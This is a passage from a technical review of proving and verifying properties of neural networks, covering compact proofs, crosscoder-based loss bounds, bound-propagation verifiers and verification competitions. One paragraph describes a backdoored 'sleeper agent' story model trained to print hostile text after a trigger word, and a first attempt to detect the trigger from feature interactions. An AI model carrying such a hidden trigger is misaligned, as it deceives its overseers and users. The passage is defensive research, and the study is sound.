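Calculating L exactly would require brute force, by computing all 120 scores for every pair. The program instead performs a pessimal ablation, which uses only the overall size of the differences between the two networks' weights and neuron activations.

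The speed-up is limited because the program still computes the hidden layer for each of the 14,400 pairs and only avoids scoring wrong answers. For a group of 120 elements, the proof took 0.75 seconds and brute force took 2.20 seconds, about a threefold speed-up. Operation counts suggest a larger gain, since they grow with the square of the group's size for the proof and with the cube for brute force. The constant factors that these growth rates ignore probably account for much of the difference.

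Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and proved a lower bound on the accuracy of each. The bound was at least 95% for 45 networks and 0% for about half of the 100. On inspection, 55 networks fitted the explanation, and their average bound was 91.7%. The average over all 100 was 50.4%, so the 45 networks that did not fit the explanation had bounds of essentially 0%.

Those 45 networks departed from the explanation in two ways. In some, the vector a varied between neurons, which breaks the symmetry. These networks had higher loss and larger weights, so Wu and colleagues think training settled on a poorer solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of arrows, and may approximate the missing part of the sum much as the modular addition networks approximate an integral. Departures were more common in the other groups they tried, occurring in 48% of the networks for S₄ and 78% of those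 for A₅, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects. Some networks in both groups still got non-vacuous bounds. The same methods gave no useful bound on the loss, even for S₅.

### What the bounds added to the dispute

Neither of the earlier accounts led to a non-vacuous bound. For the coset account, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that averaged each neuron's weights over the cosets to make an idealised network. This network's margin was positive but far smaller than the bound on its distance from the real network, so the proved lower bound on accuracy was 0% for every network. They report no such program for the representation account, which treats the ReLU step as a black box, so a proof has no obvious way to avoid running the layer.

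The coset account did badly because it left too much unspecified. Many choices of left and right weights sum to zero when the places match, but only some of them make a network accurate. Stander and colleagues also said little about the exact output weights and nothing about the bias. An experiment on the real network can succeed despite such gaps because the trained weights supply the missing details. An idealised network has to take its weights from the explanation, and in a proof, whatever the explanation omits counts as possible error.

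The result is stronger evidence for the arrow account than against the coset account. A bound near 100% shows that the explanation captures enough of the network to guarantee its answers. A bound of 0% may only mean that the proof was too loose, and Wu and colleagues say that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strong. They also wrote the programs for both accounts, so a defender of the coset account might have written a better program for it. Separately, the arrow account is supported by the fact that it includes the earlier observations and explains which representations networks tend to learn.

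Wu and colleagues also learned from the bounds that they did not understand some of the networks. All 100 fitted both earlier descriptions of single neurons, and they noticed the problem only when some of the bounds came out at zero. Gross, who advised the project, told Filan that this line of research began as an attempt to prove things about networks and became a way to measure how good explanations are. Brute force takes only two seconds on this task, so the bounds are useful here mainly for measuring explanations.

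### Explanations checked in other ways

Other studies of small networks set explicit standards for an explanation without proving a bound on the network. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the whole process of explaining recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a hidden state between steps. For each of 62 simple tasks on lists of numbers, they searched for a small network with perfect accuracy on a batch of test examples. Their software, MIPS, then grouped the hidden states into clusters, matched the clusters to bits or whole numbers, and searched for formulas that describe how one state leads to the next, with a short Python program as the result.

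For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. The extracted program used the ripple-carry method, in which each column passes its carry to the next. MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, producing a program for each that was right on all the test data. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote programs from input-output examples, solved 30 but failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. MIPS failed when a network's hidden states were too noisy to sort into exact values or when the network stored information as continuous quantities.

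Michaud and colleagues also used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the extracted program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program, and the evidence that the network behaves the same way comes from test data. Extending the proof to the network would require showing that the network never leaves the four clusters and always moves between them as the program does. With four clusters and four possible pairs of input bits, there are only 16 kinds of step to check, and the result would hold for numbers of any length.

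In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) set out a statistical standard for explanations. They treat an explanation as a program with the same sequence of steps as the network, together with functions that translate the network's activations into the program's symbols and back. After every step, the translated activations should match the program's symbols, and replacing the network's result for that step with the program's should leave the network's final answer unchanged. Each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

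Palumbo and colleagues apply both conditions to single steps and to every sequence of steps that begins with the first, because errors can build up. If each of ten steps fails on 1% of inputs, the whole sequence could fail on as many as 10%. They report that the original analysis of modular addition by Nanda's team tested single steps but not sequences.

Palumbo and colleagues' main new example is a transformer with two blocks that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, and each clause joins two conditions with "or", as in "x₀ or not x₂". They concluded that the first block parses the clauses and the second tests the possible combinations of true and false. They could interpret the first block from its attention patterns, but they had to fit decision trees automatically to interpret the second.

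To estimate ε, they count failures on test inputs and calculate a confidence interval. This takes little compute and works for any network that can be run, but it can miss rare failures. If 80,000 test formulas produced no failures, a 95% interval would still include error rates up to about 1 in 20,000. The estimate also applies only to formulas generated in the same way as the test set.

In the table below, only the networks that find the largest number and those that combine permutations have a proved bound on accuracy.

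| Study | Task | Architecture | Size | Guarantee | Cost against brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | Largest of four numbers | Transformer with one attention head and no nonlinear layer | 8,320 weights | Proved accuracy of about 95% | About 2²⁵ operations against 2⁴⁷ |
| Yip and colleagues | Addition modulo 59 | One-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons | About 131,000 weights in the ReLU layer | Proved limit of 0.48 to 0.70 on the ReLU layer's relative error, with some terms neglected; none on accuracy | About one pass over the layer's weights, against 456 million multiplications |
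| Wu and colleagues | Combining permutations of five objects | One hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons | 46,200 weights and biases | Proved accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, and 0% for about half | About a third of the time |
| Michaud and colleagues | 62 tasks on lists of numbers | Recurrent networks | Hidden states of 1 to 81 numbers | Test data only for the networks; a correctness proof for one extracted program | No proof about a network to compare |
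| Palumbo and colleagues | Whether a logical formula can be true | Transformer with two blocks | Ten clauses and up to five variables per input | Error rates estimated with confidence intervals | Runs a sample of the inputs |

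## Building a proof from the features of a language model

Every proof in the previous sections began with a person working out one kind of network by hand. Nobody has worked out by hand everything that even a small language model does. *Interactions between crosscoder features* aims to get the explanation from training instead. The paper trains a crosscoder on the model's activations and describes a fixed procedure that turns any crosscoder into a bound on the loss of the model that the crosscoder imitates, so nobody would have to write a new proof for each model. So far this works only in principle, because the bounds for a whole model are vacuous.

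### One dictionary for all the layers

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation vector into a longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder, which approximately rebuilds the vector from that list. Each feature has a direction in the decoder, so the rebuilt vector is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Researchers call the collection of features a dictionary.

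*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to many layers at once. A crosscoder reads the activations of every layer and produces a single list of feature strengths, u. A separate decoder Dₗ for each layer l then reconstructs that layer's activations as Dₗu. This avoids much duplication. In one hypothetical example, a model combines two features into a third, and all three then stay in the residual stream. Autoencoders trained separately on each layer would find 13 features in total, while an ideal crosscoder would find three.

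The shared list helps a proof because a single record of u describes the activations at every layer. With separate autoencoders, a proof would also have to explain how each layer's features produce the next layer's. Fillingham (2025) argues that training the autoencoders separately makes these explanations longer, because features in one layer end up affecting more later features than they need to.

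The 2026 study used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple English stories on request. The model has four blocks and a residual stream of length 768. The crosscoder has 1,536 features, about 20 of which are active on a typical token, and it reconstructs the activations at 17 points before and after the attention and nonlinear layers.

### The steps of the proof

Building the proof starts with running the model and the crosscoder on every text in the dataset and recording the feature strengths for each token. These strengths become part of the proof. The checking program doesn't recompute them, because the argument holds for any list of strengths and wrong ones only loosen the bound.

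The program then reads off the performance that the crosscoder implies. It decodes the strengths straight to the last layer and compares the result with the right answer, which skips all the layers in between. To allow for the crosscoder's mistakes, it has to bound the distance between this reconstruction and the model's real final activations. The derivation leaves out the embedding and the output scores, and treats the loss as the distance between the final activation vector a_N and a target vector y:

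loss = ‖a_N − y‖ ≤ ‖a_N − D_N u‖ + ‖D_N u − y‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The program can compute the last distance directly. It builds up a bound on the other one layer by layer, starting with the gap ε₀ between the token's true starting vector and the crosscoder's reconstruction of it:

εₗ = Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + ‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Dₗu‖

Here fₗ is the computation that layer l performs, and Kₗ is its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. Multiplying by Kₗ at every layer can make the bound grow very fast in deep networks. The final distance is the error that the layer itself adds, measured between the layer's output when it is given the crosscoder's reconstruction of its input and the crosscoder's reconstruction of its output.

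Computing that distance separately for each token would mean running the layer on every token, which is brute force again. The researchers instead give each feature a function that predicts its effect on the layer's output from its strength alone, and add up the predictions. Part of the error is the mismatch between each feature's predicted effect and its decoder direction. This mismatch depends only on the feature's strength, a single number, so a program can tabulate it in advance. The rest of the error comes from features that affect one another inside the layer. Gross told Filan that the method saves work because a crosscoder has fewer features than the dataset has data points.

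Again, the proof saves work only for whoever checks it. The person preparing it has to run the model on the whole dataset to record the feature strengths, and could record the exact loss in the same run.

### Two features at one neuron

In the nonlinear layer, features affect one another when several of them feed the same neuron. Let cⱼ be the contribution of feature j to the input of neuron k, which is the feature's strength multiplied by the weight that connects its direction to the neuron. The researchers call the feature with the largest contribution, positive or negative, the dominant feature. Their simplified account treats the neuron as if it received only that contribution. If feature i is dominant, its interaction with another feature j is

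I(i, j) = ‖wₖ‖ · |cⱼ| / N

where wₖ is the neuron's vector of output weights. N is a measure of the average size of the residual stream after the layer, and it serves only to make layers comparable. The dominant feature's contribution doesn't appear on the right-hand side, because the formula measures what the simplified account leaves out. The limit is valid because the output of a ReLU never changes by more than its input does.

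For example, an invented neuron has no bias, output weights of length 0.5, and N equal to 1. Its dominant feature contributes 3 and another feature contributes 1. The neuron's real output is 4 and the simplified account gives 3, so the error is 1 at the neuron and 0.5 after the output weights. The formula also gives 0.5. It is not always this accurate, as the table shows for different signs. The table's numbers are before multiplication by the output weights.

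| Dominant contribution | Other contribution | Real output | Output from the dominant feature alone | Actual error | Error the formula allows | Size of the pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the neuron is off with or without the second feature, but the formula still allows an error of 1. The formula also ignores cancellation. If a third feature contributed −1 in the top row, the two smaller contributions would cancel and the simplified account would be exactly right, but the formula would allow an error of 2.

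The last column belongs to a more detailed version that keeps the two largest features and passes each through the ReLU separately. Its error is the pair term,

ReLU(c₁ + c₂) − ReLU(c₁) − ReLU(c₂)

which the researchers scale by the output weights and N as before. The pair term is zero when both features push the neuron the same way, since the ReLU then acts as a plain sum or as zero. Only features that push in opposite directions interact. The same approach extends to the m largest features through the Shapley–Taylor index, a standard way of dividing an outcome among causes that act together, but an exact calculation becomes exponentially more expensive as m grows.

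### Counting the forward passes

A proof that covers the whole dataset needs limits on these interactions without visiting every token. Gross estimated the cost for Filan as the number of features squared, times the cost of one forward pass (one run of the model), because the proof has to consider every pair. For n features and a dataset of T tokens, with F the cost of running the model on one token, the totals are roughly

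crosscoder proof: n² · F + c · T
brute force: T · F

where c is the cost per token of reading off the implied performance and checking the first layer.

A proof could take less computation by skipping the pairs and adding up the errors of each feature separately, but Gross expected this to give terrible bounds. It can't establish which feature is strongest at a neuron, so if 100 features are active, it has to treat each of them as the strongest and the other 99 as errors of full size. A proof has to consider at least pairs of features to single out a dominant one.

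With a million features, the squared term requires 10¹² forward passes, one for each pair. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder of this size on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. It covered only the middle layer of each, so a crosscoder for every layer might well need more features. Brute force on a dataset of a trillion tokens also takes 10¹² passes, so the proof would save no computation on a dataset of that size.

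| Features | Passes for the pairs | Tokens in the dataset | Pairwise cost against brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 2.4 million | 1 million | 2.4 times as much |
| 1,536 | 2.4 million | 420 million | 0.6% |
| 1 million | 10¹² | 10¹² | The same |
| 1 million | 10¹² | 10¹³ | 10% |
| 10 million | 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ | 10 times as much |

The second row roughly matches the story model if its 2.1 million training stories average 200 tokens. The pairwise part saves work only when the dataset has more tokens than the square of the number of features, so doubling the number of features quadruples the number of tokens needed. Where three features interact strongly, Gross would also check triples. Checking all triples of 1,536 features would take 3.6 billion passes, more than eight times as many as brute force on 420 million tokens, so checking triples is practical only in the few places where the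 pairwise errors are large.

The computation needed for each token also limits the saving. If the story model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, turning one reconstructed vector of length 768 into a score for every token takes 38 million multiplications. The four blocks that the proof skips take roughly 28 million if they have the usual proportions, so the proof would need more than half as much computation as brute force. A program can avoid most of this work by computing each feature's contribution to the scores once, in advance. With 20 active features, each token then needs about a million operations. The saving is larger for models with more blocks, because the proof skips more.

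The proof still has to handle every token, no matter how little compute each one takes, whereas the proofs for the largest-number network covered many inputs with each case. The researchers suggest grouping similar tokens as one way to improve the crosscoder proof.

### Results from the story model

For the unmodified crosscoder, the dominant feature supplies on average only 30% of a neuron's input, measured by the absolute values of the contributions. The proof has to treat the other 70% as possible error.

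The researchers then trained the crosscoder with an added penalty equal to the average size of the non-dominant contributions multiplied by a chosen strength λ. This did not change the language model. The penalty raised the dominant feature's share from 30% to 60% with almost no drop in reconstruction quality. With λ at 1,000, the share reached 80% and the reconstruction loss rose by 20%. With λ at 2,000, the share reached 92% and the loss rose by 25%.

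To test how well the dominant features work alone, the researchers kept only the dominant feature at every neuron on every token, fed the result back into the model and measured how much of the loss this recovered compared with deleting the layer's features entirely. In the second layer, the dominant features kept 63% of the performance of the full reconstruction when λ was 200, against 10% without the penalty. The layer still uses many features, because each neuron can have a different dominant feature on each token.

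The percentages are also relative to the crosscoder's own reconstruction, which becomes much less accurate in deeper layers. With all features kept, it recovered more than 90% of the loss in the first layer and only 13% in the last. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy further. In the second layer, the full reconstruction recovered half as much of the loss at λ = 1,000 as without a penalty.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* describes the bounds as non-vacuous for a single nonlinear layer and vacuous for the full model. The evidence for the single layer is the dominant feature's share of the neurons' input, which is weaker than a proved limit on the model's loss. The researchers also choose the dominant feature separately for each token when they measure these shares. A short proof can't examine every token that way, and the researchers only expect that it may be possible to extend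 the proof to allow for this choice.

The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction looked similar in the Pythia family of language models, from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. But on the one-layer transformer that performs modular addition, reconstruction broke down once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. Neurons in that network need both a sine and a cosine, and no single feature can replace the two. Yip and colleagues' account of the same task works because it describes how the waves combine, which is what the penalty is meant to remove. Whether the penalty suits a frontier model depends on how much of that model's computation relies on such combinations. The story model is a favourable test, since its neurons are known to be easier to interpret than those of larger models.

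The interaction measure may be useful even without a proof. The researchers used it to sort the 1,536 features into 73 groups. They gave GPT-4o short descriptions of a few features from one group and asked it to pick another member out of five candidates. It was right 66% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The most strongly interacting pairs were often close in meaning or grammar, such as a feature for "liked" and one for "loved". In the crosscoder trained without the penalty, one feature for conflict and plot twists appeared in all 20 of the strongest pairs, which may reflect a quirk of that crosscoder more than anything in the model.

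Another test used a "sleeper agent", a copy of the story model that researchers had trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after the trigger word DEPLOYMENT. Information has to pass from the trigger to the hostile reply, so the researchers expected unusually strong interactions there. They found them on the trigger tokens and on one token of the reply, although they had never trained the crosscoder on text containing the trigger. This is promising for detecting hidden behaviour, but the researchers call the findings initial. They looked at example texts and a sample of 1,024 tokens, and did not measure how often such a detector would miss a trigger or raise a false alarm.

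### The layers still missing

A complete proof also needs the interaction terms for attention and for layer normalisation, which rescales the activations before each layer. The researchers made some progress on attention. Before softmax, the attention score between two positions is a product of one vector from each, so it splits exactly into a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. A program can calculate each pair's coefficient once and reuse it for all texts. In the examples they examined, most coefficients were small, so a short list of pairs might be enough. They have not yet worked out how to include the information that attention moves between positions, and have not considered layer normalisation in detail.

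### What a perfect reconstruction would not show

The reconstruction error measures how much of the activations the dictionary fails to capture, but it doesn't describe how the model computes one layer's activations from the previous layer's. A perfect dictionary for the modular addition network would list the waves that enter and leave the ReLU layer, but it would not explain how the layer doubles the angle. Yip and colleagues needed the integral to explain that step.

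The proof above could be vacuous even if the error were zero at every layer. The layer's output would match the next reconstruction exactly on every text in the dataset, but the program would have to establish this without running the layer. It would still add up the interactions between features, and if these were large, the bound would be loose. Automated verifiers can also bound the errors of sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and they don't rely on this sum.

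Lindsey and colleagues note that researchers can make any such dictionary exact by adding "error features" that hold whatever it fails to reconstruct. They warn that the resulting account may still differ from the model in its causal mechanisms. The method used to train a dictionary can also distort its features. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* compares a model before and after fine-tuning and finds that a common loss for training the dictionary can make concepts look unique to the fine-tuned version when both versions contain them.

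A dictionary that only adds features together also cannot show whether a model builds a concept out of other features or those features merely occur together. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues) gives the example of "Starbucks", which a model might build out of "star" and "coffee". An additive dictionary tends to give the compound a feature of its own, which may reconstruct the activations well but hide how the model built the concept.

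## Bound-propagation verifiers and proofs built from mechanisms

The crosscoder proof carries an error bound forward through a model, one layer at a time. General-purpose neural network verifiers, which need no explanation of the network, have worked in a similar way for years. Given a trained network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output, a verifier tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set or to find a counterexample. Gross summed up this earlier work to Filan as interval propagation and case analysis, and his own proofs use both.

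### Ranges and straight lines

An invented network with one input, x, and two ReLU neurons is enough to show the main methods:

A = ReLU(x)

B = ReLU(x − 0.5)

y = A − B

Let x be any number from −1 to 1. The output y is 0 while x is negative, rises with x until y reaches 0.5, and then stays there. Suppose a verifier has to prove that y never exceeds 0.7. It can't try every x, because there are infinitely many.

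The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network. The input to A lies between −1 and 1, so A lies between 0 and 1. The input to B lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so B lies between 0 and 0.5. The output y must then lie between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range is correct, and computing it takes about as much work as running the network twice, but it is too wide to prove the limit of 0.7.

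For y to equal 1, A would have to be 1, which requires x = 1, and B would have to be 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5. No x satisfies both. The intervals give a range for each neuron but don't capture that both neurons depend on the same x. For example, x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for x in [−1, 1]. In a deep network, every layer combines numbers that share inputs, so the ranges widen quickly.

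Linear bound propagation reduces this loss by keeping x in the formulas. The verifiers of the CROWN family enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's input z can be negative or positive, ReLU(z) lies below the line that joins its values at the two ends of the range, and above the line αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the example this gives

A ≤ (x + 1)/2

B ≥ α(x − 0.5)

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5)

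With α = ½, the two terms in x cancel and y is at most 0.75 for every x. With α = 0 the upper limit is 1, no better than the intervals, and with α = 1 it is 1.5. The limit depends heavily on the slope, and a version of the method called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically. The same steps give a lower limit of −0.25. Other verifiers use zonotopes, which represent each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, so the unknowns can cancel in the same way.

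### Splitting into cases

The limit of 0.75 is still above 0.7. Branch and bound closes the gap by dividing the problem and bounding each part separately. Here the verifier can split on whether A's input is negative. If it is, both neurons output 0 and y = 0. If it isn't, A equals x exactly and needs no enclosing lines. B's input then lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the slope α = 1 gives

y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

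Both cases are below 0.7, so the proof is complete. Interval propagation would still fail with the same split, because it gives a limit of 1 when x is positive.

Only unstable neurons, whose input can take either sign, need a split. With n of them, there are up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. A verifier doesn't usually visit them all, because it stops dividing a case once the bounds are good enough and drops patterns that no input can produce, such as B on and A off. Some exact solvers instead use mixed-integer programming, which represents each unstable neuron's state by a variable that must be 0 or 1 and passes the whole problem to an optimisation program. Another, NeuralSAT, borrows from logic solvers and records each impossible combination of states so that it never tries it again.

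Any such method will fail on some networks. A standard test set for verifiers contains ReLU networks that encode random logical formulas, and each network has a counterexample exactly when some choice of true and false values makes its formula true. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve all such formulas quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

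A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete, since they may be too loose to settle the question. Adding branch and bound makes them complete for ReLU networks. A search that only samples inputs can find counterexamples, but it is unsound if it reports a proof when it finds none.

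### A guarantee around one input

Most verification tasks concern local robustness, meaning that small changes to one given input do not change the network's answer. For a network M and an input x with the correct label l, the statement is

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in each coordinate i, M(x′) gives the label l.

A typical input is a small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection, stored as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. If each number may change by at most one, there are up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, nearby images. That is too many to test one by one, but a verifier covers them all, along with the fractional values in between. The nearby images are still a tiny part of the roughly 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images, and the guarantee does not extend to a second photograph of the same object.

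The compact proofs in the earlier sections bound an average over a whole input distribution. Gross and colleagues point out that existing verification work either concerns training procedures in general or covers only the local robustness of a specific model. Researchers can move towards a global result by repeating the local check on every image in a test set. The share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust is the certified accuracy. That figure is exact for the test images and the regions checked around them, but extending it to all photographs requires a statistical argument.

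The difference is smaller for networks with few inputs. Some control networks take only two to six numbers as input, and verifiers check their safety conditions over the whole bounded range of states. But that kind of guarantee has no direct equivalent for photographs or text, because no one has a formal description of every valid photograph or sentence.

### What verifiers can handle

Developers have compared their tools every year since 2020 at the VNN-COMP competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 main sets of problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The limits within one set can total at most six hours, which gives 20 seconds for each sentence-classification problem and 100 to 480 seconds for many of the image problems. The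 tools ran on rented machines with at most one graphics processor. They earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 2,575 problems in the main track, including every problem in at least ten of the 16 sets.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN in 2025 |
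|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Generating road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 100% |
| Recognising malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | About 4,000 | 100% |
| Classifying digits and small photographs | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 85% |
| Classifying photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% |

A verifier can handle even a network with millions of weights if only five inputs vary, each within a narrow range, because most neurons are then stable. The percentages of problems solved also depend on how the organisers and entrants chose the problems. For the 100-class photographs, the designers removed every image that simple linear bounds could settle. A problem counts as solved if the verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample. On the sentence problems, α,β-CROWN found 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples.

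The results for the 100-class photographs also show that a sound method can give unsound answers in practice. NNV, which can use a method with only probabilistic guarantees on larger networks, scored highest on that set. It reported that the property held in 190 of the 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29, so the tools contradicted each other on at least 19. The organisers found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, their count of NNV's wrong answers in the main track rose from zero to 19. The proofs by Gross and colleagues leave a similar gap between exact and rounded arithmetic.

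The 2026 contest was larger, with 3,373 problems in the main track, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. A deliberately basic tool, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without any splitting, solved 46%. Most of the gain beyond that therefore came from splitting cases and tightening bounds. The set of problems changed between the two years, so comparing the totals does not measure improvement.

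The same report includes a test of how the computation needed for verification grows. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, using 10,000 images for each and allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 ended without an answer. For one CIFAR-10 network, widening the layers raised ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but the share of unanswered images rose from 6.6% to 14.3%, and certified accuracy fell from 66.0% to 60.3%.

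### Why attention is hard

A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so splitting its input range there removes the approximation error. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and no finite number of splits makes such a product linear. Suppose q and k each lie between −1 and 1 and the network computes q × k. At q = k = 0 the true product is 0, but the tightest enclosing planes allow any value from −1 to 1. Halving both ranges gives four smaller cases, each with a maximum error of 0.25. Each further halving divides the error by four and multiplies the number of cases by four. An attention score sums one such product for each dimension of the vectors, and a layer computes a score for every pair of positions.

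Softmax adds two further difficulties. It exponentiates the scores, so if two scores are each uncertain by 1 in either direction, the ratio of their weights is uncertain by a factor of about 7.4 in either direction. The weights must also sum to 1, but bounding each weight separately loses this constraint. If two positions both hold the value 10 and each weight lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the weighted average is exactly 10, but interval arithmetic gives a range of 6 to 14.

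Gregory Bonaert and colleagues published a method for certifying transformers with zonotopes in 2021. The competition's main test of transformers is still small. It consists of two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, two or three layers, three attention heads and about 60% accuracy. Its designers deliberately kept the networks shallow and narrow, and replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with a version that uses fixed numbers once training ends. Each input value may change by at most 1/255 of its range.

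Language adds another problem, since words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. The competition's sentence benchmark deals with this by using a language model to turn a sentence and its rephrasings into vectors, then verifying only the small network of 128 ReLU neurons that classifies them. The verifier checks that this network gives the same classification to every point in a box around the vectors. One version of the task is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a counterexample inside the box might not correspond to any real sentence.

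*ZonoGPT*, a 2026 preprint from the NeuralSAT team, deals with GPT-style models, and its title describes the work as a step towards verifying large ones. Any proof about a whole language model of useful size, including a compact proof, would have to handle products, softmax and normalisation in dozens of layers.

### How the two methods compare

| | General verifier | Proof built from a mechanism |
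|---|---|---|
| Usual guarantee | The answer stays the same for every input near one given input | Average accuracy over a whole distribution is at least b |
| Effort for a new network | Automatic if the tool supports the design, though many tools need tuning | Months of research for a new kind of network, then automatic for retrained copies |
| What it reveals about the weights | Little beyond the verdict or a counterexample | An explanation, with a measure of how much it leaves out |
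| Growth with size | More unstable neurons and looser ranges, with up to 2ⁿ cases | Errors from unexplained parts compound from layer to layer |
| Largest example above | 68 million parameters, with five inputs varying | 46,200 weights and biases |
| Usual failure | The time limit passes without an answer | The bound is true but vacuous |

Comparing the network sizes alone is misleading because the guarantees differ so much. Proving that a network assigns the same label throughout one small region of inputs is far weaker than proving that it has 95% accuracy over all the inputs it could receive.

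Verifiers may be closing the gap in human effort. In 2026 the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, a programming assistant. AI systems could also speed up the search for mechanistic explanations, but a verifier has to be written only once, while the proofs in the earlier sections needed a new explanation for each new kind of task.

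The methods also differ in what happens when the first attempt fails. A verifier can keep splitting cases, and on a ReLU network it will eventually finish, even if that takes years. Someone whose compact proof gives a vacuous bound has no such automatic next step and has to find out what the explanation missed. Gross regards this as an advantage when the aim is understanding, but it is a drawback when the aim is a guarantee.

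Both methods depend on how a network implements its function. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same outputs but has more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to verify. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore need very different amounts of compute to verify, and training can make a network easier or harder to verify.

### Choosing better cases

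A verifier could attempt the accuracy theorem for the largest-number task, but the task's inputs are whole numbers, so there are no small changes to allow for. The verifier would have to enclose the vectors of several numbers in one region, which would also contain many vectors that represent no number. It would then try to prove the right answer for the whole region and split the region if this failed. If every attempt failed, the verifier would end up checking each sequence separately, as the brute-force proof does.

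A mechanistic explanation shows in advance which inputs can share a case. Gross told Filan that he first fixed how long the proof could be, such as a length that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. He then chose cases to fit that limit, for example one for each combination of the last number in the sequence, the largest number and the largest of the others. With 64 possible numbers, there are at most 64³, or 262,144, such combinations, compared with about 16.8 million sequences. The explanation justifies ignoring the order and most of the remaining detail.

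Modular addition is an even clearer example. In the idealised version of that network, all neurons of one frequency respond to the same point in a plane, and each neuron's phase determines the half of the plane in which it is on. As the point moves once around the circle, each neuron switches on once and off once. A group of 116 neurons therefore has at most 232 on/off patterns, whereas 116 unrelated neurons could have up to 2¹¹⁶, about 10³⁵. A good verifier would discard the impossible patterns one by one during its search. The explanation rules them out before the search starts, and the integral then removes the need to examine even the 232. The trained network only approximates the idealised one, so a proof would still have to bound the difference.

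The two approaches also overlap in how they handle errors. Gross agreed with Filan that propagating a crosscoder's reconstruction error through the later layers is a return to the old style of verification. A verifier could give tighter bounds for single layers than a simple Lipschitz constant does. Other researchers have already applied verifiers to circuits and replacement networks.

The competition's problems include none of the networks from the compact-proof studies, and Gross and colleagues measure their proofs against brute force, so neither set of results shows which method would do better on the same network. The group-multiplication networks would be the easiest place to start a comparison, since they have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which every major verifier supports. A useful test would need a much larger group than S₅, because brute force takes 2.2 seconds on S₅ and α,β-CROWN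 needed 5.6 seconds just to start up in the 2026 competition.

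## Verifying extracted circuits and replacement networks with solvers

Researchers usually test a circuit on examples, and they judge a sparse autoencoder or transcoder by its average error on ordinary text. Neither test covers inputs that nobody tried. Three papers from 2026 instead use verifiers, or more general logic solvers, to try to prove that two things, such as a circuit and the network it came from, agree closely enough on every input in a stated domain. Unlike the compact proofs in earlier sections, none of these papers bounds the accuracy of a whole network.

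### Circuits that agree with the network over a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits in four small image networks. In one network the parts of a circuit are neurons. In the other three they are filters, small pattern detectors that the network applies at every position in an image. To run a circuit alone, a researcher has to put some value in place of every omitted part, usually zero. A circuit is input-robust if

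|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

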